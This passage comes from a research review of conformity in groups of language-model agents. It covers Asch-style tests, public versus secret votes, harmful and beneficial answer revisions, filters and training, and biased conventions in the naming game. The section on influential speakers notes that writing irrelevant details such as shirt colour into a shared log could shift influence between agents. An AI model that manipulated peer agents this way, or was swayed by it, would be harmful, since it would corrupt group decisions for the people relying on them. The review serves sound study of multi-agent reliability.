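### Acting out a famous result

Textbooks describe Asch's experiment so often that a model may have learned how the subjects are supposed to behave. In August 2026, researchers tested this by giving three open models a text version of the line task, in which five scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer. Some prompts described the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and others as a routine perception task. A disguised version replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols.

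Without the experiment's name, conformity was zero in all three models on the lines and below 1% on the symbols. Naming the experiment changed nothing for Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B, but it raised conformity in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 83% on the lines and 39% on the symbols. In some of its conforming answers, gpt-oss-120B stated the correct length and then said it was following the group.

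The clearest sign of recall came when the prompt named the experiment and described the agent as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B then conformed on 46% of the line questions but only 4% of the symbol questions, as expected if it remembered the original experiment. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B conformed on 97% of the line questions and 86% of the symbol questions.

The name may have worked as an instruction, because "conformity experiment" fairly clearly implies what the model should do. Giving the task a wrong name would help to check this, but the researchers didn't try it. Either way, recognition is a poor explanation for most of the conformity described so far. The unnamed line task was the textbook version, so the models could easily have recognised it, yet they ignored the majority. Agents in other experiments abandoned answers about science and history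 in prompts that never mentioned Asch.

### Public votes and influential speakers

Bito and colleagues compared public and secret votes in six models, using their question about which fruit to display in a room. The prompt gave the agent a private preference for one of two fruits and included the information that some others at the meeting preferred the second. With four such peers, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed them more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Publicity hardly affected GPT-5.1, but it conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review, and also conformed more when told that it would keep working with the same people. Llama 3.1 8B never followed its peers, even when they had seen the room and the agent hadn't.

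Publicity gives an agent no evidence about which fruit looks better and doesn't change how often the fruit's name appears, so neither evidence nor repetition explains the difference. The result also agrees with the smaller effect of visible answers that Bellina and colleagues found in most of their models. But the evidence is weak. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, with at least three of the models on a setting that makes repeated outputs nearly identical, so the repetitions do little to test whether the result would hold under other wordings. The agent's preference was also easy to give up, because the prompt had assigned it only a few lines earlier.

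Bito and colleagues then shifted influence toward particular speakers by adding an invented history. In it, agent_57 had spoken first in two past discussions, several others had agreed, and the group had adopted the proposal. When agent_57 then preferred the other fruit, four of the six models followed it more often than they followed a speaker with no such history. Such a history could be evidence of good judgement, so following agent_57 isn't necessarily deference.

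Following a peer because of its shirt color is harder to defend. The history now mentioned that agent_57 wore a green shirt, and a newcomer wearing either green or yellow stated the preference. Three models followed the newcomer more often when it wore green, one followed it less often, and two never followed it. If the effect is real, anyone who can write to a shared log could use an irrelevant detail to give one speaker's influence to another.

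### Groups that hide their dissent

The strongest-sounding claim about social pressure concerns pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it in public because each believes the others accept it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts gave 16 of them private reasons to oppose it and the other 4 reasons to support it. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64% and 94% of the dissenters failed to oppose the policy in public. In a smaller test with only GPT-4o mini, the figure was between 55% and 65% for groups of 10, 20, 30 and 40 agents, each with 80% dissenters.

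The prompts created much of this situation. Each dissenter read a description of why most people seemed to support the policy, which was false, and was told to share its thoughts "while fitting in". An agent that keeps quiet under these instructions is following them, so the main results provide little evidence about spontaneous conformity.

YS also ran the discussions without either instruction. Average conformity fell from 85% to 72%, but the drop varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92% to 52%, and Kimi-K2.7 only from 94% to 92%. YS concludes that the conformity emerges from the interaction. That conclusion is too strong. The agents apparently still read who had endorsed the policy, in a passage written to make dissent socially costly. Neutral statements also count as conformity, so an agent that mentions both sides is scored as conforming. And YS had no condition in which a dissenter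 spoke publicly without hearing anyone else, which would show how much of the mildness is just the way these models talk about policies. The automatic scoring doesn't seem to inflate the rates, since human readers found more conformity than it did in a check on GPT-4o mini (70% against 58%).

Some results don't fit a simple evidence-based account either. YS had one agent break the silence in different ways and counted the scenarios in which open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. With GPT-4o, this happened in 64% of scenarios when the agent said several people privately shared its concerns, but in only 25% when it reported an anonymous poll showing 80% opposed. The poll is the better evidence, unless the agents doubted it had taken place.

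### What the internal states show

Training on human approval is one possible reason that models follow their peers. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared models trained this way with their base versions, which had only learned to predict text. Both versions saw other models argue for a wrong answer to questions they could answer correctly alone. Across four model families and three ways of presenting the peers, the base models gave in at least as often as the trained ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Approval training therefore isn't necessary for this behaviour. In one comparison, the trained version of Qwen gave in much less often than the base version (38% versus 92%).

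In the approval-trained Llama 3.1 8B, three unattributed arguments for the wrong answer changed 36% of right answers. Adding the sentence "All three perspectives agree the answer is X" raised this to 81%, although the model could already read everything in that sentence from the arguments themselves. Naming the three models as well did not raise it further.

Kumarappan and Mujoo then used activation patching. They ran the model once on the question alone and once with the peers' arguments. They then copied the internal state from the first run into the second at one layer and checked whether the right answer came back. Copying at layers 10 to 12 (out of 32) had no effect, while copying at layer 18 or later restored almost all of the probability that the right answer had lost. This suggests that the peers' influence reaches the point where the model produces its answer around layers 14 to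 18. They also reset internal features that the peers had changed. Resetting the features that had weakened made the wrong answer less likely, but resetting those that had strengthened did almost nothing. From this they argue that peer pressure suppresses ordinary reasoning rather than switching on a separate mechanism for agreeing. The evidence is modest, because resetting the features raised the probability of the right answer by only 3.5 points.

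*Silent Dissent* examines what remains of the original answer when an agent gives in to its peers. The questions require an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify Spain, which nobody in the transcript mentions. The researchers estimated which words an intermediate state was preparing the model to say, and checked whether the middle step was among the top 100. In agents that had just adopted the peers' wrong answer, the middle step appeared there more often than an unrelated control, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5 4B, 24 in a Gemma model, 22 in Qwen3.6 27B and only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

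The agents could have picked up the middle step from their own earlier answer, which was still in the prompt. With that answer hidden, the signal was present in all four models, at 25 to 43 points. Artificially strengthening it brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5 4B and 19% for Qwen3.6 27B, but never for Llama and almost never for Gemma. Hiding the earlier answer also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5 4B gave in from 8% to 89% of questions and lowered Llama's from 90% to 71%.

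This looks like compliance without private acceptance, at least in the Qwen models. But a model could also have worked out part of the right answer while copying the peers' answer or giving their evidence too much weight. Finding "Spain" in an internal state also doesn't mean that the agent believes the answer is Madrid.

Bito and colleagues looked more directly for the difference between social pressure and evidence. They measured how the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B changed when the vote became public and when the peers became better informed. The two changes pointed in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers. Two sentences with different meanings would probably produce different directions anyway, so the comparison needs a control with unrelated sentences before it can be used as evidence about two kinds of conformity.

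### Predictions and results

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | Removing the speakers removes most of the effect | Failed in small models |
| Social pressure | Public votes increase conformity | Held in four of six models |
| Use of evidence | Plausible answers and stated reasons persuade more | Held, including plausible answers in frontier models |
| Use of evidence | Text from a worthless source has no effect | Failed, though the effect roughly halved |
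| Use of evidence | Independent speakers count for more than one repeated line | Failed in two small models |
| Repetition | More copies of an answer have more effect | Failed in the same two models |
| Recognition of Asch | Naming the experiment increases conformity | Held in one of three models; a second also needed an agreeable persona |
| Recognition of Asch | Conformity disappears when nothing identifies the experiment | Held for the line task, failed for ordinary questions |
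| Approval training | Base models conform less | Failed in 10 of 12 comparisons |

When a question has a right answer, the best-supported explanation so far is that agents treat their peers' answers as evidence but weigh it badly. They give too little weight to their own opinion, can't tell repetition from independent agreement, and react to labels that carry no information. Support for social pressure, or something that produces the same behaviour, is strongest when there is no right answer and agents are told in the prompt that others are watching.

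## Whether agents can accept correct peers and resist mistaken ones

Treating peers' answers as evidence helps an agent only if it follows right ones more readily than wrong ones. The harmful revision rate, H, is the share of initially right answers that an agent changes to wrong ones after seeing peers. The beneficial revision rate, B, is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. If p is the agent's accuracy alone, then

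accuracy with peers = p × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × B

Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when alone, then loses 20% of its right answers (H) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones (B) after hearing from its peers. It loses 14 right answers and corrects 9 wrong ones, so its score falls to 65. An agent with the same two rates that gets only 40 right alone loses 8 and corrects 18, so its score rises to 50. An agent that gets 60 right alone breaks even, with 12 losses and 12 corrections. The more accurate an agent is alone, the more selective it has to be about accepting its peers' answers to benefit from them.

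### Misleading and correcting the same models

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both rates in the same models. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. They then answered again after reading one-line replies from six scripted peers, with their own first answer still in the prompt. The peers all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split, with three on the right answer and the others each on a different wrong one. In half of the prompts, one peer also had a title such as "team leader". These are the revision rates, in percent:

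| Peers | Harmful, no title | Harmful, one title | Beneficial, no title | Beneficial, one title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 15.6 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 30.4 |
| All wrong | 62.9 | 65.0 | – | – |
| All right | – | – | 51.5 | 54.0 |

Without titles, replacing split peers with unanimously wrong ones raised harmful revision by 47 percentage points, while replacing them with unanimously right ones raised beneficial revision by only 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. This overstates the difference because the split condition favors the right answer, which has three votes while each wrong answer has one. Harmful revision therefore starts low and beneficial revision starts high. Under unanimous peers, the rates are much closer, at 63% for harmful revision and 52% for beneficial revision.

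Part of the remaining gap probably arises because the questions a model initially missed are harder, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. Each question also has several wrong answers and only one right one, so an agent that changes its answers at random does more harm than good. Mistral 7B lost 52% of its right answers even when the peers were split.

A fairer comparison uses only the questions that the models initially got wrong. On those, 53% of answers moved to the right option when all six peers gave it, and 57% moved to a wrong option when all six peers gave that one. Qwen2.5 7B followed almost any unanimous group, losing 96% of its right answers and correcting 98% of its wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B hardly moved, losing 18% of its right answers and correcting 5% of its wrong ones. The main problem seems to be that these models barely distinguish right peers from wrong ones, rather than that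 wrong peers are especially persuasive.

In a further test, Qu and colleagues raised the number of peers with titles from one to five. Agents then switched to the titled peers' answer about 30 points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. The researchers attribute the rise to the titles, but the untitled peers always gave the opposing answer, so adding titles also changed the vote from one against five to five against one. That change could explain most of the rise even if the titles had no effect.

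### Asking the agent to reason or reflect

Qu and colleagues then tried two prompts that might make agents more selective. One asked for step-by-step reasoning before both answers. The other, called reflect-then-revise, added a final turn in which the agent looked back over the conversation and could change its answer again. These rates, in percent, combine prompts with and without titles:

| Prompt | Harmful revision, all peers wrong | Beneficial revision, all peers right |
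|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 52.7 |
| Written reasoning | 36.5 | 32.5 |
| Reflect-then-revise | 41.2 | 33.4 |

The written reasoning and reflection prompts both reduced beneficial revision along with harmful revision. Restoring the agent's first answer in a random 43% of cases would cut harmful revision to the same level as written reasoning did and leave beneficial revision at about 30%. Written reasoning left it at 32.5%, so it was only slightly more selective than chance. Random restoration that matched reflection's rate of harmful revision would leave beneficial revision at 34%, marginally higher than reflection did.

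Reflection looks more selective if we count only the revisions it reversed, which were 48% of the harmful ones and 30% of the beneficial ones. It probably also introduced new errors, because the final rates don't show this advantage. Written reasoning may anchor agents to their first attempt, which stays in the prompt. When every peer was right, agents that had reasoned in writing kept their initial wrong answer 50% of the time, compared with 27% for those that hadn't.

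Hussain and Nielbo find a more general version of this result in their 23 open models. Mitigations fall along a single trade-off, so a model that becomes more resistant to wrong peers also becomes less open to right ones. Some resistance is desirable, because one wrong peer reversed 11% of the models' right answers on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and four reversed 23%.

### Why it is hard to filter out the bad revisions

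A system could instead let agents revise freely and then undo the harmful changes. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that a change can be harmful only if the original answer was right. Deciding which changes to undo therefore amounts to judging which original answers were right, and Hu calls this ability self-knowledge. In one case, Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched to the reverse explanation after three peers chose it. To undo this change, the system would have to identify the first explanation as correct.

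Hu measured self-knowledge with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect knowledge gives 1. The scores came from signals available without an answer key, such as the model's stated confidence and the probabilities it gave each option. Across six model families, the best signal's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. Larger models had no clear advantage, at least within the Qwen2.5 family, where AUROC on science questions was 0.78 at 7 billion parameters and 0.81 at 72 billion.

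The filters were no better than these signals. One filter that caught 95% of harmful changes also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier that read the models' written reasons for changing their answers scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

Hu also tried to make models trust themselves more through steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal states. The pattern distinguishes cases where the model is right from cases where it is wrong. At moderate strengths, the rates of harmful and beneficial answer changes changed by similar amounts, within 3 points of each other in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. This makes sense if steering mostly alters how willing a model is to change any answer, right or wrong.

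The strongest steering setting reduced Qwen2.5 3B's changes away from right answers by 63 points and its changes away from wrong answers by only 30. Hu doesn't consider this a usable filter because it also prevents so many beneficial changes, but that trade-off could suit an agent that is usually right. The better objection is that the result didn't generalise. The effect was small in Llama 3.1 8B, and the same setting made Qwen2.5 32B abandon right answers 21 points more often.

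Hu's argument shows that filtering and self-knowledge are the same problem, but not how well a model could solve it. The AUROC figures are the best Hu's methods achieved, and Hu acknowledges that they are lower bounds. The argument also treats every change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, although many of these changes lead to another wrong answer. An imperfect filter can still be useful. Hu simulated groups in which wrong agents initially outnumbered right ones by at least four to one. Without a filter, all of the groups settled on the wrong answer, but with a filter scoring 0.89, only 41% did.

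### Groups that revise together

When every agent in a group revises, the result depends heavily on where the group starts. Let p be the share of agents that start with the right answer, and μ the share of the wrong agents that have the same wrong answer. The right answer starts with more support than its main rival if

p > μ × (1 − p), or equivalently p > μ / (1 + μ)

Hu measured μ at 0.61, which puts the threshold at 38%, or 37% after correcting for differences in confidence. Real groups of agents switched from wrong to right near that point. Groups that started mostly right usually ended right, while those that started mostly wrong rarely did. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents didn't help. A group of different models scored 60 to 66% on questions about common misconceptions, below its best member's 71 to 77%.

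Debates in which agents exchange arguments have some of the same problems. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), groups of Qwen2.5 7B agents reached 60.7% accuracy on hard exam questions after debating, and 66.7% when each agent reconsidered its answer alone. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the agents' initial answers, but unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than after private reflection. Those errors are particularly hard to catch because no agent dissents.

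Hu advises adding information before agents revise, for example with a search tool or a calculation that checks the answer. This is sensible, but Hu did not test it. The experiments did find that a unanimously wrong panel of peers caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one.

### Can a tuned level of conformity help?

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Herd Behavior* that designers can control how strongly agents follow one another and that the right level improves a group's results.

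The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, which answered a question and then saw one peer's answer. They compared the agent's self-confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, with its "perceived confidence" in the peer, the probability it had assigned to the peer's answer. Perceived confidence therefore measures how plausible the agent already found the peer's answer, not how sure the peer sounded. The agent switched most often when its self-confidence was low and the peer's answer was plausible. It switched 48% of the time when the peer gave the agent's second choice and 29% when the peer gave its last choice.

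Kawada and Kellis's formula predicts a similar pattern, since a peer needs less influence to move an agent to an answer it already found likely. The gap in confidence protects right answers only if the agent tends to be more confident when it is right, so this protection has the same limit Hu describes. On factual questions, seeing a peer give the agent's second choice lowered accuracy from 49% to 45%.

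Agents also generally changed their answers more when the prompt listed the peers who disagreed with them before those who agreed. A designer could therefore use the order to increase or reduce conformity, but since order is unrelated to which peers are right, there is no obvious way to use it to make conformity more selective.

To test the claim about group results, Cho and colleagues had five agents answer 500 difficult questions and then revise after seeing one another's answers. In the condition meant to strengthen conformity, the prompt said that the peers had graduate degrees, gave reasons for their answers and listed disagreeing peers first. In the condition meant to weaken it, the peers had high school diplomas and gave no reasons, and agreeing peers came first. Cho and colleagues counted a group as right only if all five agents gave the right answer. The last column, which divides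 that figure by the share of unanimous groups, shows how often a unanimous answer was right. All figures are percentages:

| Condition | Agents that changed their answer | Unanimous groups | Unanimous and right | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, no peers | – | 28 | 23 | 82 |
| Peers shown in a random format | 55 | 56 | 18 | 32 |
| Conformity strengthened | 63 | 54 | 29 | 54 |
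| Conformity weakened | 36 | 69 | 16 | 23 |

The groups did best in the condition meant to strengthen conformity, but conformity may not have been the cause, because the peers in that condition also always gave reasons, which gave the agents more information. Cho and colleagues also tried changing conformity without changing the information, by telling agents to "be agreeable" or "be stubborn". Neither instruction affected how often agents changed their answers to these questions, so the comparison couldn't show whether more conformity helps. The last column also suggests caution, since unanimity was much better evidence when the agents had worked separately.

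### Quiz partners with a history

In real systems, agents often know something about their peers' past answers. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built this into KAIROS, a benchmark in which an agent takes part in a quiz with three to six scripted players. The agent reads four earlier rounds before answering the current question. Each player then does one of three things:

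- repeats the answer that the agent gave when alone
- gives a wrong answer that the agent finds plausible
- gives the right answer if the agent was wrong, or the least plausible wrong answer if the agent was right.

The history in Song and colleagues' study records how often the players had agreed with the agent. They describe it as a record of reliability, but the published version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, more accurately calls it rapport. Past agreement made agents more willing to follow players who now disagreed with them, whether or not those players were right. When past agreement rose from 0% to 100%, the share of right answers that Qwen2.5 14B gave up for implausible wrong ones increased from 26% to 49%. The share of wrong answers that it corrected when players offered the right one increased only from 67% to 73%.

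Song and colleagues report that models switch from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, which they treat as a structural weakness. But the experiment's design makes that outcome likely, because the players are right only about a third of the time. Even so, Qwen2.5 3B became more accurate with players present in three of the four question categories.

The researchers tried two kinds of training, using examples that included the players and their history. Supervised fine-tuning trained a model to reproduce the right answers. Reinforcement learning had the model attempt each question eight times, then made the attempts that scored above average more likely. These are average accuracies for five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in percent:

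| Version | Alone | With players | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 57.1 | 52.4 | 4.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.1 | 45.1 | 9.0 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 60.7 | 4.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the models' accuracy by more than eight points both alone and with peers, so accuracy still dropped by almost the same amount when peers were present. On average, the models became better at answering questions but not clearly better at handling peers. Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the drop.

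Song and colleagues got more encouraging results when they included other players in the training examples for reinforcement learning. Compared with training without other players, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on reasoning problems from 65% to 74% when other players were present, but lowered its score when working alone from 84% to 77%.

Prompts helped less. Telling models to think independently, as BenchForm's researchers had, left average accuracy with players at 52.4%, and asking them to reflect lowered it to 48.2%. Instructions to think independently can look more useful than they are if researchers only test models alone. With these instructions, Qwen2.5 3B's score on mathematics problems rose from 32% to 63% when it worked alone, but it still scored only 34% with players.

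The published version concludes that larger models resist influence better and benefit more from prompts. In the first version, the 3-billion-parameter models lost the smallest share of their accuracy, so the effect of size was inconsistent across the models tested.

### Training on both right and wrong peers

The best evidence that a model can learn both to accept correct peers and to resist mistaken ones comes from training that rewards both. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared training models to resist wrong answers, to accept right ones, and to do a balanced mix of both. Models trained only to resist became very poor at accepting right answers, and models trained only to accept became worse at resisting wrong ones. The balanced mix gave two Llama models their best results on every measure. It also made a team of a strong and a weaker model accurate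 regardless of which spoke first, whereas the order had affected the team's accuracy without this training.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) gives some further support. Including peers' answers in the training examples improved individual accuracy in the final round of debate in seven of eight cases. An 8-billion-parameter model, for example, rose from 51.5% to 57.8% on mathematics problems. Accuracy before the agents saw one another's answers improved in only five cases, and modestly, so much of the gain probably came from using peers' answers better.

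These results are compatible with Hu's argument, because training can improve a model's ability to tell when it is right, and a peer that explains its answer gives the agent something to check. Both Hu and Qu et al. showed agents answers without explanations.

Explanations alone are not enough for agents to accept correct peers and resist mistaken ones. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which agents kept their answer after seeing only a peer's answer but switched after reading the full reasoning. In 30% of these cases the agent went from wrong to right, in 34% it went from right to wrong, and in the rest it was wrong both times. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) argues that ordinary debate never requires an agent to find the specific error in a particular peer's reasoning, and proposes making that an explicit step.

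Of the methods tested so far, only training on a mixture of right and wrong peers has good evidence of improving both acceptance of correct peers and resistance to mistaken ones. The prompts mostly raised or lowered agents' overall willingness to change their answers, and no filter reliably identified the harmful changes. The successful training experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. They tested persuasion and debate, so they don't show whether a trained agent could also resist a large group that is unanimously wrong.

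## How agents agree on biased conventions in the naming game

In most of the experiments so far, the peers followed a script and only the tested agent could change its answer. When all the agents adapt to one another, they can settle on a choice that nobody planned. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which players try to use the same name for something and no name is better than any other. It began as a computer simulation in the 1990s, and people have since played it in laboratories.

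Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with groups of 24 agents, all using the same model. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt lists both names and the points from its last five interactions, and gives it the goal of maximising its own score. The program shuffles the list of names every time, so a name can't become the convention because of its position.

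The agents aren't told that they belong to a group. The prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, so after an agent has met five different partners, its prompt describes five rounds with the same partner. The agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group, and none of them sees an overall count of names, unlike in populations where every agent can see what the majority does.

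When agents chose names from a set of ten letters, groups running each of four models came to use a single letter. Groups running Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about round 15, while those running Llama 2 70B took longer. Larger groups have more interactions per round. Llama 3 also reached agreement in groups of 200 and when agents could choose from all 26 letters.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found similar results with other models. The models that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple rule-following agents in the original simulations, although one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs.

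### A preference that appears only with a history

Groups settled on some of the ten letters far more often than others, although all were equally good as conventions. Part of the reason is individual bias. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose A on their first move, and their groups always settled on A. But individual Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no detectable preference among the ten letters, yet their groups still favoured some of them.

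To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically significant preference on its first move. Out of 40 groups for each model, M became the convention in all 40 with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude. The Claude result could be luck, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Llama 3 is a clear case of collective bias, because its result could not be luck and its agents had chosen M slightly less often than Q on their first move (48.7%).

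Llama 3.1's first three choices show where the bias comes from. With an empty memory, it chooses M 50.8% of the time. Before its second choice, an agent has one of four memories, depending on which names it and its partner used. It almost always repeats the name after a match and switches to its partner's name after a mismatch. Averaged over the four memories, it chooses M 48.7% of the time, still no significant preference.

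This rule of repeating after a match and switching after a mismatch can't bring a group to agreement. When an agent using Q meets one using M, both switch, so the number of agents using each name stays the same. The totals change only if agents switch more readily from one name to the other than back.

By the third choice, they do. The likely memories now come in mirrored pairs, which are identical except that Q and M trade places. An agent that treated the names alike would choose M after one memory exactly as often as it chose Q after the mirror image, so its two probabilities of choosing M would add up to 1. In this table, "M–Q" means that the agent used M and its partner used Q:

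| Last two interactions | Probability of M | Probability of M after the mirror image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 0.848 | 0.549 | 1.397 |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 0.936 | 0.159 | 1.095 |
| Q–M, then M–M | 1.000 | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| M–M, then M–M | 0.999 | 0.011 | 1.010 |

All four sums are above 1, and the average of the eight probabilities is 0.563. Nearly four fifths of the excess comes from the first row, where the agent has failed to match twice. In that row, the agent chooses M with a probability of 0.848 if its partners used Q and then M, but chooses Q with a probability of only 0.451 if they used M and then Q. As more agents use M, more of them remember meeting it or matching on it, and they become more likely to use it again.

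Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that isolated agents reveal little about collective bias. That is true of agents with an empty memory, but the table comes from giving single agents particular histories and recording their choices. Llama 3.1 prefers M only after certain histories. Single agents therefore already have this preference, and interacting in a group gives them histories that a test with an empty memory doesn't cover.

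Llama 3 groups still favoured one name when the names were random six-character strings and when the researchers reworded the prompt. The base version of Llama 3.1 also developed a preference between two random strings, choosing one of them 50.6% of the time with an empty memory and 63.0% after one interaction. So the bias doesn't require instruction training, at least in single choices. But not every pair of names produces a bias. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, F won 24 times out of 40, which is well within chance.

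### How many committed agents overturn a convention

A group that has agreed on a name usually keeps it. To test how firmly, Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement on one letter and introduced committed agents, which always use the other letter whatever happens. The tipping point is the share of committed agents at which the rest of the population switches to their choice. These are the numbers of committed agents needed:

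| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

M, the name that groups favoured, was harder to overturn than Q in every model except Claude, whose groups had shown the weakest preference for M. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q for M without any committed agents, while Llama 2 groups gave up M only when committed agents made up two thirds of the group. In an experiment with people, the tipping point was 25%, and theoretical predictions range from 10% to 40%.

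The differences between models are only rough. Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, so committed agents could fill their memories sooner, and the researchers ran each Llama 3 test just three times. For the other models, a group's switch counted only if it happened within 30 rounds.

### From 24 agents to thousands

Running a live model for every choice takes too much compute with thousands of agents. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) instead read the probability of each word from the model's output in advance, for every possible history. There are only 1,365 histories with two words and a memory of five interactions. Simulated agents then drew their words from the recorded probabilities.

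The shortcut appears to work. In Flint and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper, the recorded probabilities for Phi-4 differed significantly from live choices after 4 of 64 histories, about as many as chance would produce. Simulated groups also behaved much like live ones in the three cases the researchers compared.

They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes. In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' individual biases in three ways, each of which occurred with both GPT-4o and Llama:

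- It amplified them. Agents leaned toward "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" even more often.
- It created a bias where there was none. Agents were neutral between "White" and "African", and groups favoured "African".
- It reversed them. Agents leaned toward "straight" over "gay", and groups favoured "gay".

Simple simulated agents with a fixed preference produce only the first effect. The direction of the bias also depended on the model. QwQ and Phi-4 groups favoured "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference. The words refer to nothing in this game, so a group that agrees on the label "African" has not expressed a view about people.

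For every pair, the favoured word won more often as the group grew, until it always won. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of the time in groups of 3, 72.0% in groups of 10, 98.1% in groups of 100 and 100% in groups of 1,000. (The preprint gave 62.6% for the smallest groups.) The group size at which the favoured word always won ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

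Tests on small groups can therefore be misleading. Llama groups favoured "gay" over "straight" only when they had at least six members, so a trial with four agents would not have revealed the reversal. Large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", never reached agreement. Group size still had an effect when agents could add a short reason for each choice, but Flint and colleagues did not establish whether reversals also occur in that version.

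### Why large groups become predictable

Chance matters less in a large group because random first choices split more evenly. Four neutral agents will split 3–1 or 4–0 on their first choices more than 60% of the time, and the leading word can then spread before any subtle preference has an effect. With 1,000 agents, the first split is almost always within about three percentage points of even. A lead that small seldom decides the outcome, whereas a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to mismatches favors the same word at every interaction.

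*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) describes a shift, as groups grow, from drift, where luck determines the winning convention, to selection, where a weak bias does. When GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

Tanaka also explains why a completely neutral group would still reach agreement. In this model, each agent has a probability for each label, and a listener updates its probabilities by

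x′ = (1 − α) × x + α × y

where x is the listener's current set of probabilities, y the message it receives and α how strongly it adapts. If speakers sent their full probabilities, agents that were all evenly divided would stay that way forever. But a speaker has to say one word. The listener takes that random pick as evidence and becomes more likely to say the word itself, so an accident can spread through the group.

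For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the individual agents with an equation for the share x_k of agents that have memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave memory k after a new interaction, and the second counts agents that move into it. Agents with memories i and j meet in proportion to x_i × x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has memory k. The equation is deterministic, so a group that starts with empty memories can follow only one path.

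A large group starting from empty memories settles on the favoured word for one of two reasons. For some pairs of words, agreement on the other word is unstable, and a few deviations are enough to destroy it. For other pairs, that agreement is stable, and the group would keep it if an experimenter started every agent there, but a large group never reaches it from empty memories.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that such a convention no longer counts as a norm. It defines a norm as a regularity that the members of a group maintain by affecting something that matters to one another, and that could have turned out differently in another group under similar conditions. Small groups playing the naming game meet this definition, because some settle on one word and some on the other. Above the threshold size, every group that agrees chooses the same word, so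 the model's preferences and the rules of the game fixed the outcome from the start. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, but it also matters in practice, because someone who knows how a model responds to each history could predict a large group's convention before it forms, but not a small group's.

### When agents meet only some of the others

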